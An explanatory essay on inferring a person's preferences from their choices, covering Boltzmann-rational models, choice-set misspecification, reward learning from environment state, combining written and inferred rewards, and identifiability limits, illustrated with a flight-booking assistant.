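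Suppose a traveller can book a safe connection, worth 0, or a tight one. The tight connection gives an even chance of arriving early, worth 2, or missing the second flight, worth -4, so its average value is -1. The causal method predicts that the traveller books it 27% of the time. Weighting complete histories by their rewards predicts 79%, because the history with the early arrival gets much more weight than the one with the missed flight. An assistant using the second method would conclude from a run of safe bookings that the traveller hardly cares about arriving early.

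*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, still teaches the older version, as a way to deal with the infinitely many reward functions that could explain an expert's behaviour. Both methods usually produce a single set of weights, whereas Bayesian IRL keeps a probability for every candidate, so it is better suited to deciding when to ask for clarification. However, Gleave and Toyer noted in 2022 that Bayesian IRL had worked only in fairly simple environments, while the causal entropy family had scaled to simulated robots with continuous movement.

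### Other behaviour as a choice

Bookings are not the only choices the assistant sees. The traveller may cancel a reservation, complain about one, or switch the assistant off. Jeon and colleagues argue that a system can interpret all of these by answering two questions. What options did the person have? And what course of action by the system does each option stand for? They call the options the choice set and the link to the system's behaviour the grounding. The probability that the person does c is then

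P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / sum of exp(β r(ψ(c′))) over all c′ in C

where C is the choice set and ψ(c) is the behaviour that c stands for. In the flight calculation, C contained two flights and each stood for itself. The table translates some of the paper's other cases, most of which concern robots, into booking terms.

| What the traveller does | What else they could have done | What the assistant compares |
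|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two itineraries it shows them | Picked the other one | The two itineraries |
| Moves a booked flight from 14:00 to 16:00 | Made some other change | The amended trip and the trips other changes would have produced |
| Switches the assistant off halfway through a booking | Let it carry on | Stopping at that point and completing the plan |
| Marks a booking as bad | Marked it as good | The booking and the one they were expecting |

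A person who switches an assistant off, even without giving a reason, has chosen to do so over doing nothing. The assistant can infer that stopping was better than what it was about to do, and can apply that to later bookings. A system that treated the switch-off only as an interruption would resume the same plan the next morning.

The last row is based on studies showing that people reward and punish a machine according to how well it does compared with what they expected. For example, a traveller who praises a mediocre booking may only have expected a worse one.

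Different kinds of evidence narrow the candidates in different ways. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room with a rug. If the person compares two routes that both reach the goal, the robot can learn what they think of walking on the rug, but not how much they want the goal. A demonstrated route provides evidence about both, because the person could have walked somewhere other than the goal. Bıyık and colleagues similarly point out that a choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, while a demonstration can carry far more. They prove that a robot learns most efficiently by taking demonstrations first and asking for comparisons afterwards.

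If the pieces of evidence are independent given the person's preference, the system multiplies their probabilities, using a separate β for each kind of evidence. A deliberate answer to a question might get a higher β than a hurried correction.

The weak point is the grounding, which is how the robot translates a person's choice into behaviour of its own. Bıyık and colleagues cite a study in which people wanted an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drove themselves. A robot that assumed people wanted it to drive as they do would misjudge those people's preferences, however many hours of their driving it observed. Likewise, a traveller who has run through airports to make tight connections may not want an assistant to book more of them.

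### When the system is wrong about the options

The formula compares what the person chose with the other options in the choice set, so a mistake about the set changes the conclusion. Suppose the one-stop flight had sold out before the traveller made their first booking. Either kind of traveller would have booked direct, so the assistant should stay at 0.50. If it wrongly assumes both flights were available, it moves to 0.88.

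The shopper who bought the flashy packet of peanuts because they hadn't noticed the cheaper one is an example. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan classify such mistakes by whether the best option was really open to the person, and by how the set of options the robot assumes relates to the person's actual set. They also measure the damage these mistakes do.

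The tests used four simulated grids with lava and a goal. A simulated person picked the best available route, and the robot inferred a reward from that route, then planned its own. Regret here is how much less true reward the robot gets than a robot that knew the person's real options.

| Best option open to the person? | Options the robot assumes | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Some of the person's options, and no others | 0.04 |
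| Yes | All of the person's options, and others | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some of the person's options, and others | −0.001 |
| No | All of the person's options, and others | 0.228 |
| No | Some of the person's options, and others | 2.059 |

As long as the person could take the best route, the mistakes made almost no difference on average. In the first two rows, swapping the robot's set with the person's turns one case into the other and exactly reverses the effect. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret across both kinds of mistake is zero. Some mistakes helped by making the robot more confident in a reward that happened to be correct.

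The damage in the last row comes from a small number of very bad cases. The median regret was zero in every class, but the worst case in that row was almost 25. For example, a traveller's employer might use a booking site that offers only two flights, both with stops, and the traveller books the less unpleasant one. The assistant mistakenly believes that the site also offered direct flights at the same price, and doesn't know about the worse flight. The booked flight is then the worst on the assistant's list, and the natural explanation is that the traveller enjoys changing planes.

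Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should lean towards assuming a large choice set. If the assumed set contains everything the person could have done, it normally contains something worse than what they did, which stops the robot from drawing the opposite conclusion. But the advice doesn't protect a person who had only one option, such as the peanut shopper, who noticed a single packet.

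The person's set can also be smaller for reasons the system could not look up. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people take "goal" to mean the place to finish. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several and assumed that the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. That one extra route led the robot to infer a badly wrong reward. For a booking assistant, a stored copy of the search results would remove the error about sold-out flights, but not the error about flights on the second page that the traveller never scrolled to.

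### Evidence left in the surroundings

A system may be able to observe the results of people's choices without having a record of the choices themselves. For example, Alice's robot might start work in a room where she has been walking around for some time and find a vase there intact. Shah and colleagues built an algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), to learn preferences from such evidence.

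It treats the room as the last frame of a film whose earlier frames are missing. For each candidate reward θ, the probability of finding the room in its present state s₀ is

P(s₀ | θ) = sum of P(history | θ) over all histories that end in s₀

The causal entropy model gives the probability of each history. The system looks for the θ that makes the present state most probable by repeatedly adjusting a guess. Each adjustment is the average of the changes that the possible histories would make to the guess, weighted by how probable each history is under the current guess. The system can add up these contributions one time step at a time, so it doesn't need to list the histories individually.

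*Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) explains the idea in terms of effort. If a vase stands in Alice's way, keeping it intact takes effort, so it would be unlikely to stay intact unless she cared about it. A dusty vase is little evidence of what she wants, because dust settles on it either way.

Shah and colleagues built several small test rooms and gave the robot in each a reward that left something out. They compared RLSP with following the written reward alone and with two simple forms of caution. One penalises any departure from the room's original features. The other penalises actions that make some states of the room unreachable.

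| Test | Written reward alone | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost possibilities | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, full reward | Succeeds | Partly | Partly | Succeeds |
| Batteries, reward omits the train | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
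| Far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the train room, a toy train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot that is penalized for change breaks the train at once, because a broken train stops moving. RLSP learns that Alice wants the train intact and doesn't care where on the track it is, since a preference about its position wouldn't help explain the state of the room.

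In the apple room, the written reward is zero everywhere. The basket holds two apples, and the RLSP robot knows that it was empty earlier. The robot infers that Alice must have picked them, so it continues harvesting. In the battery room, the train stops unless someone gives it a new battery. One of the two original batteries is gone and the train is still running, so the robot infers that Alice wants the train to run. It puts in the remaining battery even when its written reward mentions only the purple door. The cautious robots treat using up a battery as damage.

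Even where the robots behave correctly, they can infer spurious preferences. The battery robot also learns a dislike of batteries, because a wish to be rid of batteries would explain the missing one almost as well as a wish to keep the train running. The vase robot learns a slight liking for carpet, because most of Alice's likely paths cross some. In a new room, either spurious preference could affect the robot's behaviour.

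The far-away vase is a case where the method fails. It stands well off any sensible route from Alice's start to her goal, but directly on the robot's route. Alice would have left it intact whether she treasured it or had never noticed it. The robot infers a weight near zero and breaks it. The traveller's bookings can have the same flaw. If every one-stop flight used to land after nine, a traveller with morning meetings would have booked direct whether or not they minded stops, and the record would not help in judging a newly added one-stop flight that lands early.

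Not knowing where Alice had started helped the robot. Because it treated every starting position as equally likely, it had to consider that she might have set out from the purple door, with the vase on her shortest route. The intact vase was then evidence that she preferred not to break it, so the robot went round it. But the inference was weaker in some other rooms. For example, the robot learned a smaller penalty for breaking the vase in the middle of the first room, because it considered histories in which Alice had never come near it.

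The inference also depends on how long the robot assumes Alice has been acting. If it assumes she has taken only one or two steps, almost any goal could explain them. If it assumes too long a past, it becomes even more confident about what to avoid, because the vase seems to have stayed intact for longer, but it underestimates how much Alice wants other things done. For example, if it thinks she picked only two apples in a hundred steps, it will infer that she doesn't care much about apples.

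All of these rooms are tiny grids in which the robot knew exactly what every action would do and had a ready-made list of features. The method also finds only preferences that people's own actions have satisfied. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen, which people want in the atmosphere but did nothing to put there.

### Combining the inferred reward with the written one

The assistant now has two rewards, one that the traveller wrote and one that it inferred. Shah and colleagues simply add them:

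θ_final = θ_Alice + λθ_spec

Here θ_Alice denotes the inferred weights, θ_spec denotes the written weights, and λ multiplies the written reward. The larger λ is, the more the system relies on the written specification rather than on its inferences.

When the specification is silent, λ may not affect the choice. If the traveller's rule gives 100 points to any flight within its limits and 0 to any other, two flights that both qualify get 100λ each, so the choice between them depends only on the inferred reward.

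Now suppose the only direct flight costs $430, which is over the $400 limit, and the one-stop flight costs $370. From just three past direct bookings, the assistant has inferred that the traveller would pay nearly $100 to avoid a stop, so its inferred reward puts the direct flight about 40 points ahead. The written rule puts the one-stop flight 100λ points ahead. Whoever sets λ therefore decides how much the inferred preference can override the written limit. With λ at 1, the assistant books the one-stop flight. With λ below about 0.4, it books the direct flight and spends $30 more than the traveller allowed.

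A very large λ magnifies the accidental parts of the text along with the intended ones. Suppose the rule's author added 0.01 points for each dollar saved, just to break ties. When both flights qualify and the one-stop flight is $5 cheaper, it gains 0.05 points. At a λ of 2,000 it gains 100, enough to outweigh everything the assistant has learned about stops. It would be better to treat the $400 limit as a constraint that no inference can override and leave the weak preference for lower prices open to correction, but a single λ can't do this because it scales both by the same factor.

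The sum also depends on the scale of the inferred reward, which behaviour alone does not determine, because doubling every weight in a reward doesn't change which behaviour is best under it. The same λ can therefore produce deferential behaviour with one inferred reward and reckless behaviour with another, even if the same behaviour is best under both inferred rewards. Shah and colleagues tuned λ for every method they compared, but they did so in rooms where they knew the true reward, which an assistant at work does not know.

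The two rewards are bound to conflict, because people usually give instructions in order to change something. If Alice's room is messy, the inferred reward will not favour tidying it, even when she tells the robot to tidy. Shah and colleagues also tried using a prior centred on the written reward when inferring Alice's reward. This performed about as well as adding the two rewards, but it oddly assumes that Alice's own aims probably resemble the task she gives the robot. They suggest separating the inferred reward into what Alice was trying to do and what she wanted left alone, and adding only the second part to her instruction. The robot would then protect the vases without pursuing Alice's earlier goals.

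Shah and Krasheninnikov call adding the two rewards a simple heuristic, and say that ideally the robot would notice the conflict and ask Alice. Adding makes the conflict harder to notice, because the sum doesn't show that the two rewards disagreed. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives an example of this loss. Alice tells her assistant that she wants the shortest flight, which gives weights of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour. Her past bookings favour cheap flights, which gives −9 per dollar and −1 per hour. Four flights are available. If the assistant adds the two rewards, with λ multiplying the reward from Alice's statement, its choice depends on λ as follows.

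| λ | Flight with the highest total |
|---|---|
| Below 0.14 | $1, 9 hours |
| 0.14 to 1.43 | $2, 5 hours |
| 1.43 to 4.33 | $6, 2 hours |
| Above 4.33 | $9, 1 hour |

Weighting the two sources equally selects the $2 flight, which neither source favours. That flight may be a sensible compromise, or Alice may be in a hurry today. Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that the assistant should keep all four possibilities open and check with her before booking.

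Bayes' rule does not easily resolve a conflict between two sources of evidence that point strongly to different preferences. Every candidate preference makes the evidence from at least one source very improbable, so the posterior depends on the far tails of two models, at least one of which is wrong.

Their alternative, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), mixes behaviour instead of weights. The system simulates an agent that follows one reward in some proportion of cases and the other in the rest, then uses maximum causal entropy IRL to find a single reward that explains the mixed behaviour. Repeating this with different proportions gives a range of rewards. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that following any reward in this range is no worse, by Alice's true standard, than following the worse of the two originals. A variant takes each weight separately from one of the two original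 rewards, which allows more compromises between them but gives the system less definite guidance.

One experiment used a simulated cook with one reward for making cake and another for making avocado toast. Both recipes start with turning flour into dough, and no step is reversible. The best course was to make the dough and stop there until someone settled which dish to make. Adding the two rewards together tends to make the cook pursue only the larger one. The two versions of MIRD led to this least often, although the cook sometimes left the flour untouched. For a booking assistant, the equivalent of making the dough is holding a fare for a day without paying.

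## Why choices alone do not settle what a person wants

Suppose the assistant discovers that the traveller's employer paid for every earlier trip. The extra $60 for each direct flight was then not the traveller's money. The price drops out of the calculation, and the probability of a direct booking becomes

P(direct | v) = exp(βv) / (exp(βv) + 1)

Here v is still the value of avoiding a stop, and β measures how reliably the traveller picks the better option. With β at 0.05, three direct bookings raise the belief that v is $100 from 0.50 to only 0.71, rather than 0.998.

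Even that small rise depends on the assistant knowing β. The formula contains β and v only as a product, so a careless traveller who would pay $100 extra for a direct flight (β = 0.05) and a careful one who would pay $20 extra (β = 0.25) both book direct 99.3% of the time. The assistant could not tell them apart even after a thousand more bookings on the employer's account. It could if they spent their own money at a range of prices, because one would start to switch when the direct flight cost about $100 more and the other when it cost about $20 more.

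Even unlimited data on a person's choices would not single out one preference as the true one, a problem called a failure of identifiability. The first cause is that many reward functions lead to the same behaviour, even if the person always chooses well. The second is that an observer doesn't know how well the person chooses.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

The simplest example is a reward of zero for everything, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell noted in 2000 in the paper that formally introduced inverse reinforcement learning. If every outcome is worth nothing, all courses of action are equally good, so whatever the person does is optimal. An algorithm that looks for any reward under which the traveller's bookings were optimal could therefore return the zero reward.

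The Boltzmann-rational model rules this out, because someone who cared about nothing would choose at random. It doesn't rule out potential shaping, which changes a reward R as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The person takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, which is at most 1. The potential Φ can assign any number to each state. The formula adds a state's potential when the person enters it and subtracts it when they leave, so the potentials of the states in between cancel out over a whole trip. The remainder depends on the starting state, which is the same whatever the person chooses.

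Suppose the traveller would pay $50 to avoid a stop, and γ is 1. Suppose also that the airport where they change planes has a potential of 10,000, and that home and the destination each have a potential of zero.

| Journey | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Home to the connecting airport | −50 | 9,950 |
| Connecting airport to the destination | 0 | −10,000 |
| Whole one-stop trip | −50 | −50 |
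| Direct trip | 0 | 0 |

The shaped reward describes someone who is delighted to reach the connecting airport and very upset to leave it, but who would make the same bookings as the real traveller.

According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour identifies a reward for states and actions only up to this kind of shaping, however rich the data. The note partly credits the result to a 2002 paper by Magnac and Thesmar in economics, where researchers had been inferring preferences from sequences of choices for decades.

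Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly what remains ambiguous under each standard behavioural model. Under the Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models, two rewards produce the same behaviour only if they differ by potential shaping or by moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward. Neither change affects how the reward ranks courses of action in the situation where the person was observed, so the ambiguity is harmless if the task stays the same and the person behaves as the model assumes.

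Someone who never makes a mistake reveals less about their preferences than someone who sometimes does. If a perfectly rational traveller always pays $60 extra to fly direct, avoiding a stop is worth at least $60 to them, but it could be worth $61 or $600. Skalse and Abate prove that unlimited observation of such a person identifies the best courses of action but not the ranking of the others, except in a trivial case with one state and two actions. Even identifying the best ones requires the person to choose each of the equally good options at least sometimes. If the traveller likes two airlines equally but always flies with one of them, an observer can't tell that the other is just as good.

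### When the task changes

The ambiguity becomes dangerous when a system uses the inferred reward in a new situation. Suppose a tight connection gives the traveller a 10% chance of missing the second flight. Missing it costs them $500 and catching it costs nothing, so the average reward is −$50. An alternative reward function assigns −$100 to catching the flight and +$400 to missing it. Its average is also −$50, so the two fit the traveller's bookings on this route equally well. On a new route with a 30% chance of a missed flight, the true average is −$150, but the alternative gives +$50. An assistant using the alternative would pay extra for a connection that the traveller will probably regret.

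A change in the discount factor can also reverse the assistant's choice. Suppose the assistant plans with the shaped reward from the table but uses a γ of 0.99 instead of 1. The one-stop trip is then worth 9,950 − 0.99 × 10,000, or +$50, and the assistant prefers it to the direct flight. A 1% error in γ is enough because nothing limits the size of the potentials.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had presumed that a nearly correct discount factor or a nearly correct model of the environment would lead to nearly correct behaviour. Their 2024 paper shows that there is no such guarantee. If either differs at all between the old task and the new one, the rewards that fit the old behaviour include pairs that are as far apart in the new task as their measure of distance allows. (For the discount factor, this requires only that actions sometimes affect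 what happens next.)

These are worst cases, and a sensible assistant would be unlikely to infer a reward of 9,950 for reaching an airport. Restricting the form of the reward can exclude such rewards. If the reward can depend only on the traveller's location, the shaped reward in the table is impossible, because it makes reaching the destination worth −10,000 after a stop and zero after a direct flight. The lecture note gives the exact condition under which behaviour determines a reward of this restricted form, apart from an added constant. Varied evidence also helps, since bookings on both the 10% route and the 30% route would rule out the reward that favours missed flights.

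Inferred rewards have worked well in practice for tasks close to the one they were inferred from. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a system for Google Maps that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. The system recommends the kind of route it learned from, so much of the ambiguity in the inferred preferences doesn't matter.

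Economists often want to predict behaviour under conditions that nobody has experienced. For example, Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied too little for past data to show directly what a lower one would do. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax and then simulated lower taxes. Predictions about untried conditions depend more heavily on assumptions about the form of people's preferences, and the original choices can't fully test those assumptions.

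Beliefs add another unknown. *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences* describes a hand in which Alice may want to win money or to lose so that Bob is in a good mood later. She calls (pays to compare cards) if she wants money and thinks Bob has the weaker hand, or if she wants to lose and thinks he has the stronger one. Her call therefore rules out some combinations of beliefs and wishes, but it doesn't settle either. Similarly, a traveller may have avoided a connecting airport because they had heard its staff were on strike. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the study of this ambiguity from rewards to an agent's whole model of the world, and examines what the agent might do when conditions change.

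### When the person's rationality is unknown

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the traveller turns wishes into bookings. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's biases, habits and mistakes. They let the observer know exactly what the person would do in every possible situation, to show that the problem isn't a shortage of data.

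Here are four explanations of a traveller who books direct flights.

| How the traveller chooses | What the traveller wants | What a helpful assistant would book |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the flight they like most | Fewer stops | The direct flight |
| Picks the flight they like least | More stops | The one-stop flight |
| Books direct regardless of what they want | Nothing | Either flight |
| Picks whatever is most rewarding at that moment | To do exactly what they in fact do | Whatever the traveller would, slips included |

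Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward, given a suitable planner, meaning a rule that turns rewards into behaviour. The planner can ignore the reward and output the behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot show which reward a person has. They also use an earlier result about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever a system does, it falls short of the best result under some possible reward by at least half of the largest possible shortfall. They compare this to David Hume's argument that no description of what is can establish what ought to be.

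Scientists routinely choose among theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference, known as Occam's razor, doesn't solve the problem here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows:

1. Take the simplest pair of planner and reward that fits the person's behaviour. A short extra instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", produces the behaviour itself.
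2. A few more short instructions turn that behaviour into one of the degenerate pairs, such as a planner that ignores the reward together with a reward of zero.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest explanation.

The reversed explanation, in which the traveller loves stops and always picks the flight they like least, is about as complex as the true one because it adds only two minus signs. If planner p with reward R produces the behaviour, then so does −p with −R, where −p is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, because the two signs cancel.

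These results hold for any programming language that can express the extra instructions briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the true explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones. They give three arguments. First, a realistic planner must include many details about biases, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Second, people's judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions. Third, nobody has found a simple procedure for separating wishes from mistakes, despite centuries of trying.

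None of these arguments is decisive. A true explanation can be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour, since the behaviour is complex too. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the true one. Even a small difference can matter, because if each extra bit of program halves an explanation's prior probability, an explanation that is ten bits shorter is about a thousand times more probable. But a different programming language could change the difference or reverse it, and the traveller's behaviour doesn't show which language to use. The theorems therefore show that choosing the simplest explanation can't be relied on to give the right one, though they don't prove that it always gives a wrong one.

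People constantly judge one another's motives, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that this agreement must come from shared assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions and argue that observation alone can't supply them.

### The Kasparov objection

Stuart Russell has questioned whether the result matters in practice. In 1997 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, won a game against the computer Deep Blue. Nobody thinks Kasparov was trying to lose and won by mistake, although his moves fit that explanation.

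Armstrong agreed that the explanation is absurd, but said the context makes it so. He had played chess against his young daughter, tried to lose without making it obvious, and sometimes failed. If Kasparov played his own daughter for Monopoly money, a weak move might well be deliberate. An observer has to know already that Kasparov cares more about $700,000 in real money than $700,000 in Monopoly money, because the moves on the board don't show it.

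Armstrong suggested that language models may have learned the extra knowledge needed to infer what a person wants from their choices, since they are trained on huge amounts of text in which people explain one another's behaviour. He told GPT-3, an early language model, that Kasparov had made a weak queen move against Deep Blue, and asked whether Kasparov wanted to win. Its answer was that he definitely did. When the opponent was instead a young daughter Kasparov was trying to encourage, its answer was that he probably cared more about her enjoying the game.

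An assistant built on a language model is unlikely to accept absurd explanations of a person's choices, such as that a traveller who always books direct flights loves changing planes but has failed to do so on every trip. This is progress, because no amount of booking data could rule out that explanation.

The logical problem remains because text is also human behaviour. If the traveller writes "I hate changing planes", the assistant must assume that people usually mean what they write. The same text would also be consistent with people always writing the opposite of what they want. A language model gets the sensible reading from the assumptions of the people who wrote its training text and of the company that trained it, not from behaviour alone, so the remaining question is whether those assumptions suit the person in question.

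Inferences from past choices are most likely to fail where people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Suppose a traveller always books the 6 a.m. flight to save $30 and always complains afterwards. Perhaps the $30 matters more to them than the sleep, and they enjoy complaining. Or perhaps they forget, each time they book, how tired they will be. An assistant should book the early flight if it accepts the first explanation, but not if it accepts the second. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A language model can report how people typically explain such a case, but this traveller may not be typical.

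### What a wrong model of the person costs

Every practical system must assume a behavioural model, which will be at least partly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2023) work out how wrong the model can be before the inferred reward becomes unreliable, even with unlimited data.

| Assumed model | Errors that leave the full ranking correct | Errors that leave the best course of action correct |
|---|---|---|
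| The person always chooses the best action | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | A wrong value of β | Any, as long as the person chooses the best actions most often and every action sometimes |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong weight on randomness | Includes a wrong weight on randomness, but has no simple description |

The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates the most error of the three. It can still work when a traveller's mistakes follow an unusual pattern, but not when the traveller's most frequent choice is a mistake. If a booking site always lists the cheapest flight first and the traveller usually clicks on it without looking further, the model may be wrong even about which flight is best for the traveller.

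Under all three models, a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of what actions lead to makes the inferred preferences unreliable. Researchers usually choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and most methods assume that a reward loses the same proportion of its value with every step of delay. Behavioural studies suggest that people instead discount the near future steeply and the far future much less.

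Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used simulations to measure how much a wrong model of human choice harms reward inference. They simulated biased people by altering the equation that a rational planner solves. Some were too optimistic, some overestimated their control over chance events, some gave losses extra weight, and some looked only a few steps ahead. An observer then tried to infer each person's reward from their behaviour. When the observer wrongly assumed that the person was Boltzmann-rational, it often did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior beliefs.

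If the traveller forgets about tiredness when booking early flights, those bookings carry no information about how much tiredness matters to them. But an observer who assumes that the traveller weighed everything becomes more certain with each booking that tiredness doesn't matter.

When an observer knew a person's bias, irrational behaviour was often more informative than rational behaviour. In one test, a simulated driver merged into traffic, and the observer had to work out which of four rewards the driver had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four rewards, so the observer learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake when the reward put enough weight on speed. That raised the probability the observer gave to the true reward from 25% to about 50%, on a logarithmic average. In small random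 environments, every type of bias except extra weight on losses improved inference at some strength.

In many cases, the observer could beat the Boltzmann assumption with an imperfect model, such as one that had the right type of bias but not its strength, or one that gave a short-sighted person a slightly different form of short-sightedness. Chan and colleagues suggest that people might learn to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot.

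The people in these experiments were all simulated, for a reason that stems from Armstrong and Mindermann's result. To test an inference about a real person, researchers need to know what that person wants, and they can't find out without assuming something about how the person's wishes relate to their actions or words.

### People who are still finding out what they like

The methods so far assume that the person already knows what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and gives the example of someone who watches films of many genres before finding that they like thrillers best. A recommendation system that treated every early choice as a considered one would misjudge their taste. Likewise, a traveller new to flying for work may try several airlines before settling on one.

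In one model, a learner chooses actions and sees how rewarding each one is, while a predictor sees only the actions. What the predictor can infer depends on how the learner learns.

Suppose first that the learner is "no-regret", meaning that its average loss from not having always chosen the best action shrinks towards zero. The predictor can then find good actions simply by assuming that the learner's last action is best. With rewards between 0 and 1, the predictor's total loss is at most one unit more than the learner's. In tasks with several states, the predictor copies the learner's last action in each state and loses at most one extra unit per state.

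But no method can guarantee that the predictor will learn how much the learner values the other actions. Suppose a traveller always books the same airline. They may like that airline far more than the rest, or they may like all airlines equally. Either way, they have lost nothing by their choices, so they count as a no-regret learner, and the predictor gets the same record. The predictor's total error in estimating the rewards can therefore keep growing in proportion to the number of choices. An assistant could use this record to decide which airline to book, but not how much extra to pay for it or which to choose when it is full.

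The predictor can do better if the learner is Boltzmann-rational and their estimates of the rewards gradually become accurate. Such a person chooses every option at least occasionally, so the predictor can infer how much they value each option from how often they have chosen it. Suppose fares are equal, β is 0.05 per dollar, and a traveller has chosen three airlines 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. The difference in value between two airlines is the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies, divided by β. The first airline is worth about $14 more to the traveller than the second, and the second about $22 more than the third.

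Early experiments distort these frequencies, but the distortion matters less as the record grows. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the learner's total error grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices, the predictor's total error grows no faster than that rate times a logarithmic factor, so its average error shrinks towards zero. The bound is weaker when the learner rarely chooses some option, and it applies only after the learner has tried every option. The method also requires the value of β, and it fixes the sum of the rewards in advance because choices reveal only the differences between rewards.

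Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open whether a predictor can match a Boltzmann-rational learner's probabilities of choosing each action with a total error that grows only with the square root of the number of choices. They conjecture that it can, which would also guarantee that the predictor finds good actions. Their results are purely mathematical, and they acknowledge that the Boltzmann model doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning. For example, a new business traveller may settle on the first tolerable airline and never try the others, so an assistant would have no choice frequencies from which to estimate the value of those other airlines.

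## Extrapolating from a few demonstrations

Suppose the assistant has avoided every problem described so far. It knows which flights were on offer, the traveller paid for their own tickets, and the traveller's tastes are settled. Its record contains ten bookings, all direct flights that cost about $60 more than a one-stop alternative. It can still get the eleventh wrong, because a preference that fits all ten may not fit a new case.

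### How little ten choices rule out

Imagine that the traveller makes an exception and books a one-stop flight on some fraction p of trips, independently each time. The chance of ten bookings without an exception is (1 − p)¹⁰. The highest exception rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the one that brings this chance down to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

A traveller who accepts a stop on one trip in four could easily have produced this record. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of choices, so it falls slowly as the record grows.

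| Consistent choices in a row | Highest exception rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

These are upper limits, not best guesses. If the assistant starts by treating every exception rate as equally likely, it should put the chance of an exception on the eleventh trip at 1 in 12, or about 8%.

The earlier Bayesian calculation reached 99.8% after only three direct bookings because it included just two kinds of traveller and used an assumed formula for their errors. The limits in the table are much looser because they don't depend on any assumption about why the traveller makes their choices.

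Inferring a habit from ten past flights assumes that the next trip resembles the earlier ones, that the traveller's habits have not changed, and that the assistant had the pattern in mind before looking at the record. The last assumption matters because an assistant that searches the record for habits can find patterns that arose by chance. For example, the record might hold 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no details of each flight, such as whether the flight number is even. If each is equally likely to be yes or no, there is an 86% chance that at least one is the same on all ten flights.

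### Features that never varied

A detail can also stay the same for reasons unrelated to the traveller. All ten flights may have been on one airline because no other airline flies that route before nine. The record is then equally consistent with a traveller who is loyal to the airline and one who has never thought about airlines.

*CIVIL* (2025) describes a person teaching a robot to make coffee, with the cup next to a bowl in every lesson. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, which works in every lesson. More lessons with the bowl next to the cup would not correct this. Alice's demonstrations with the far-away vase had the same flaw, since nothing she did ever put the vase at risk.

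Large datasets don't necessarily solve this. Developers train general-purpose robot models on collections of many smaller datasets, and *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) traces some of these models' failures to the fact that each dataset has little variety and differs sharply from the others. If all the objects in one dataset share a colour, for instance, a model can learn to rely on that colour.

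A feature that does vary can be just as hard to interpret. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a person who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee past a laptop. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the distance to the laptop differs from one demonstration to the next. Perhaps the person doesn't care about the distance, or perhaps they couldn't attend to everything at once. Merker and colleagues express this by giving each feature its own β:

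P(path | θ, β) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁f₁ + β₂θ₂f₂ + … + βₙθₙfₙ)

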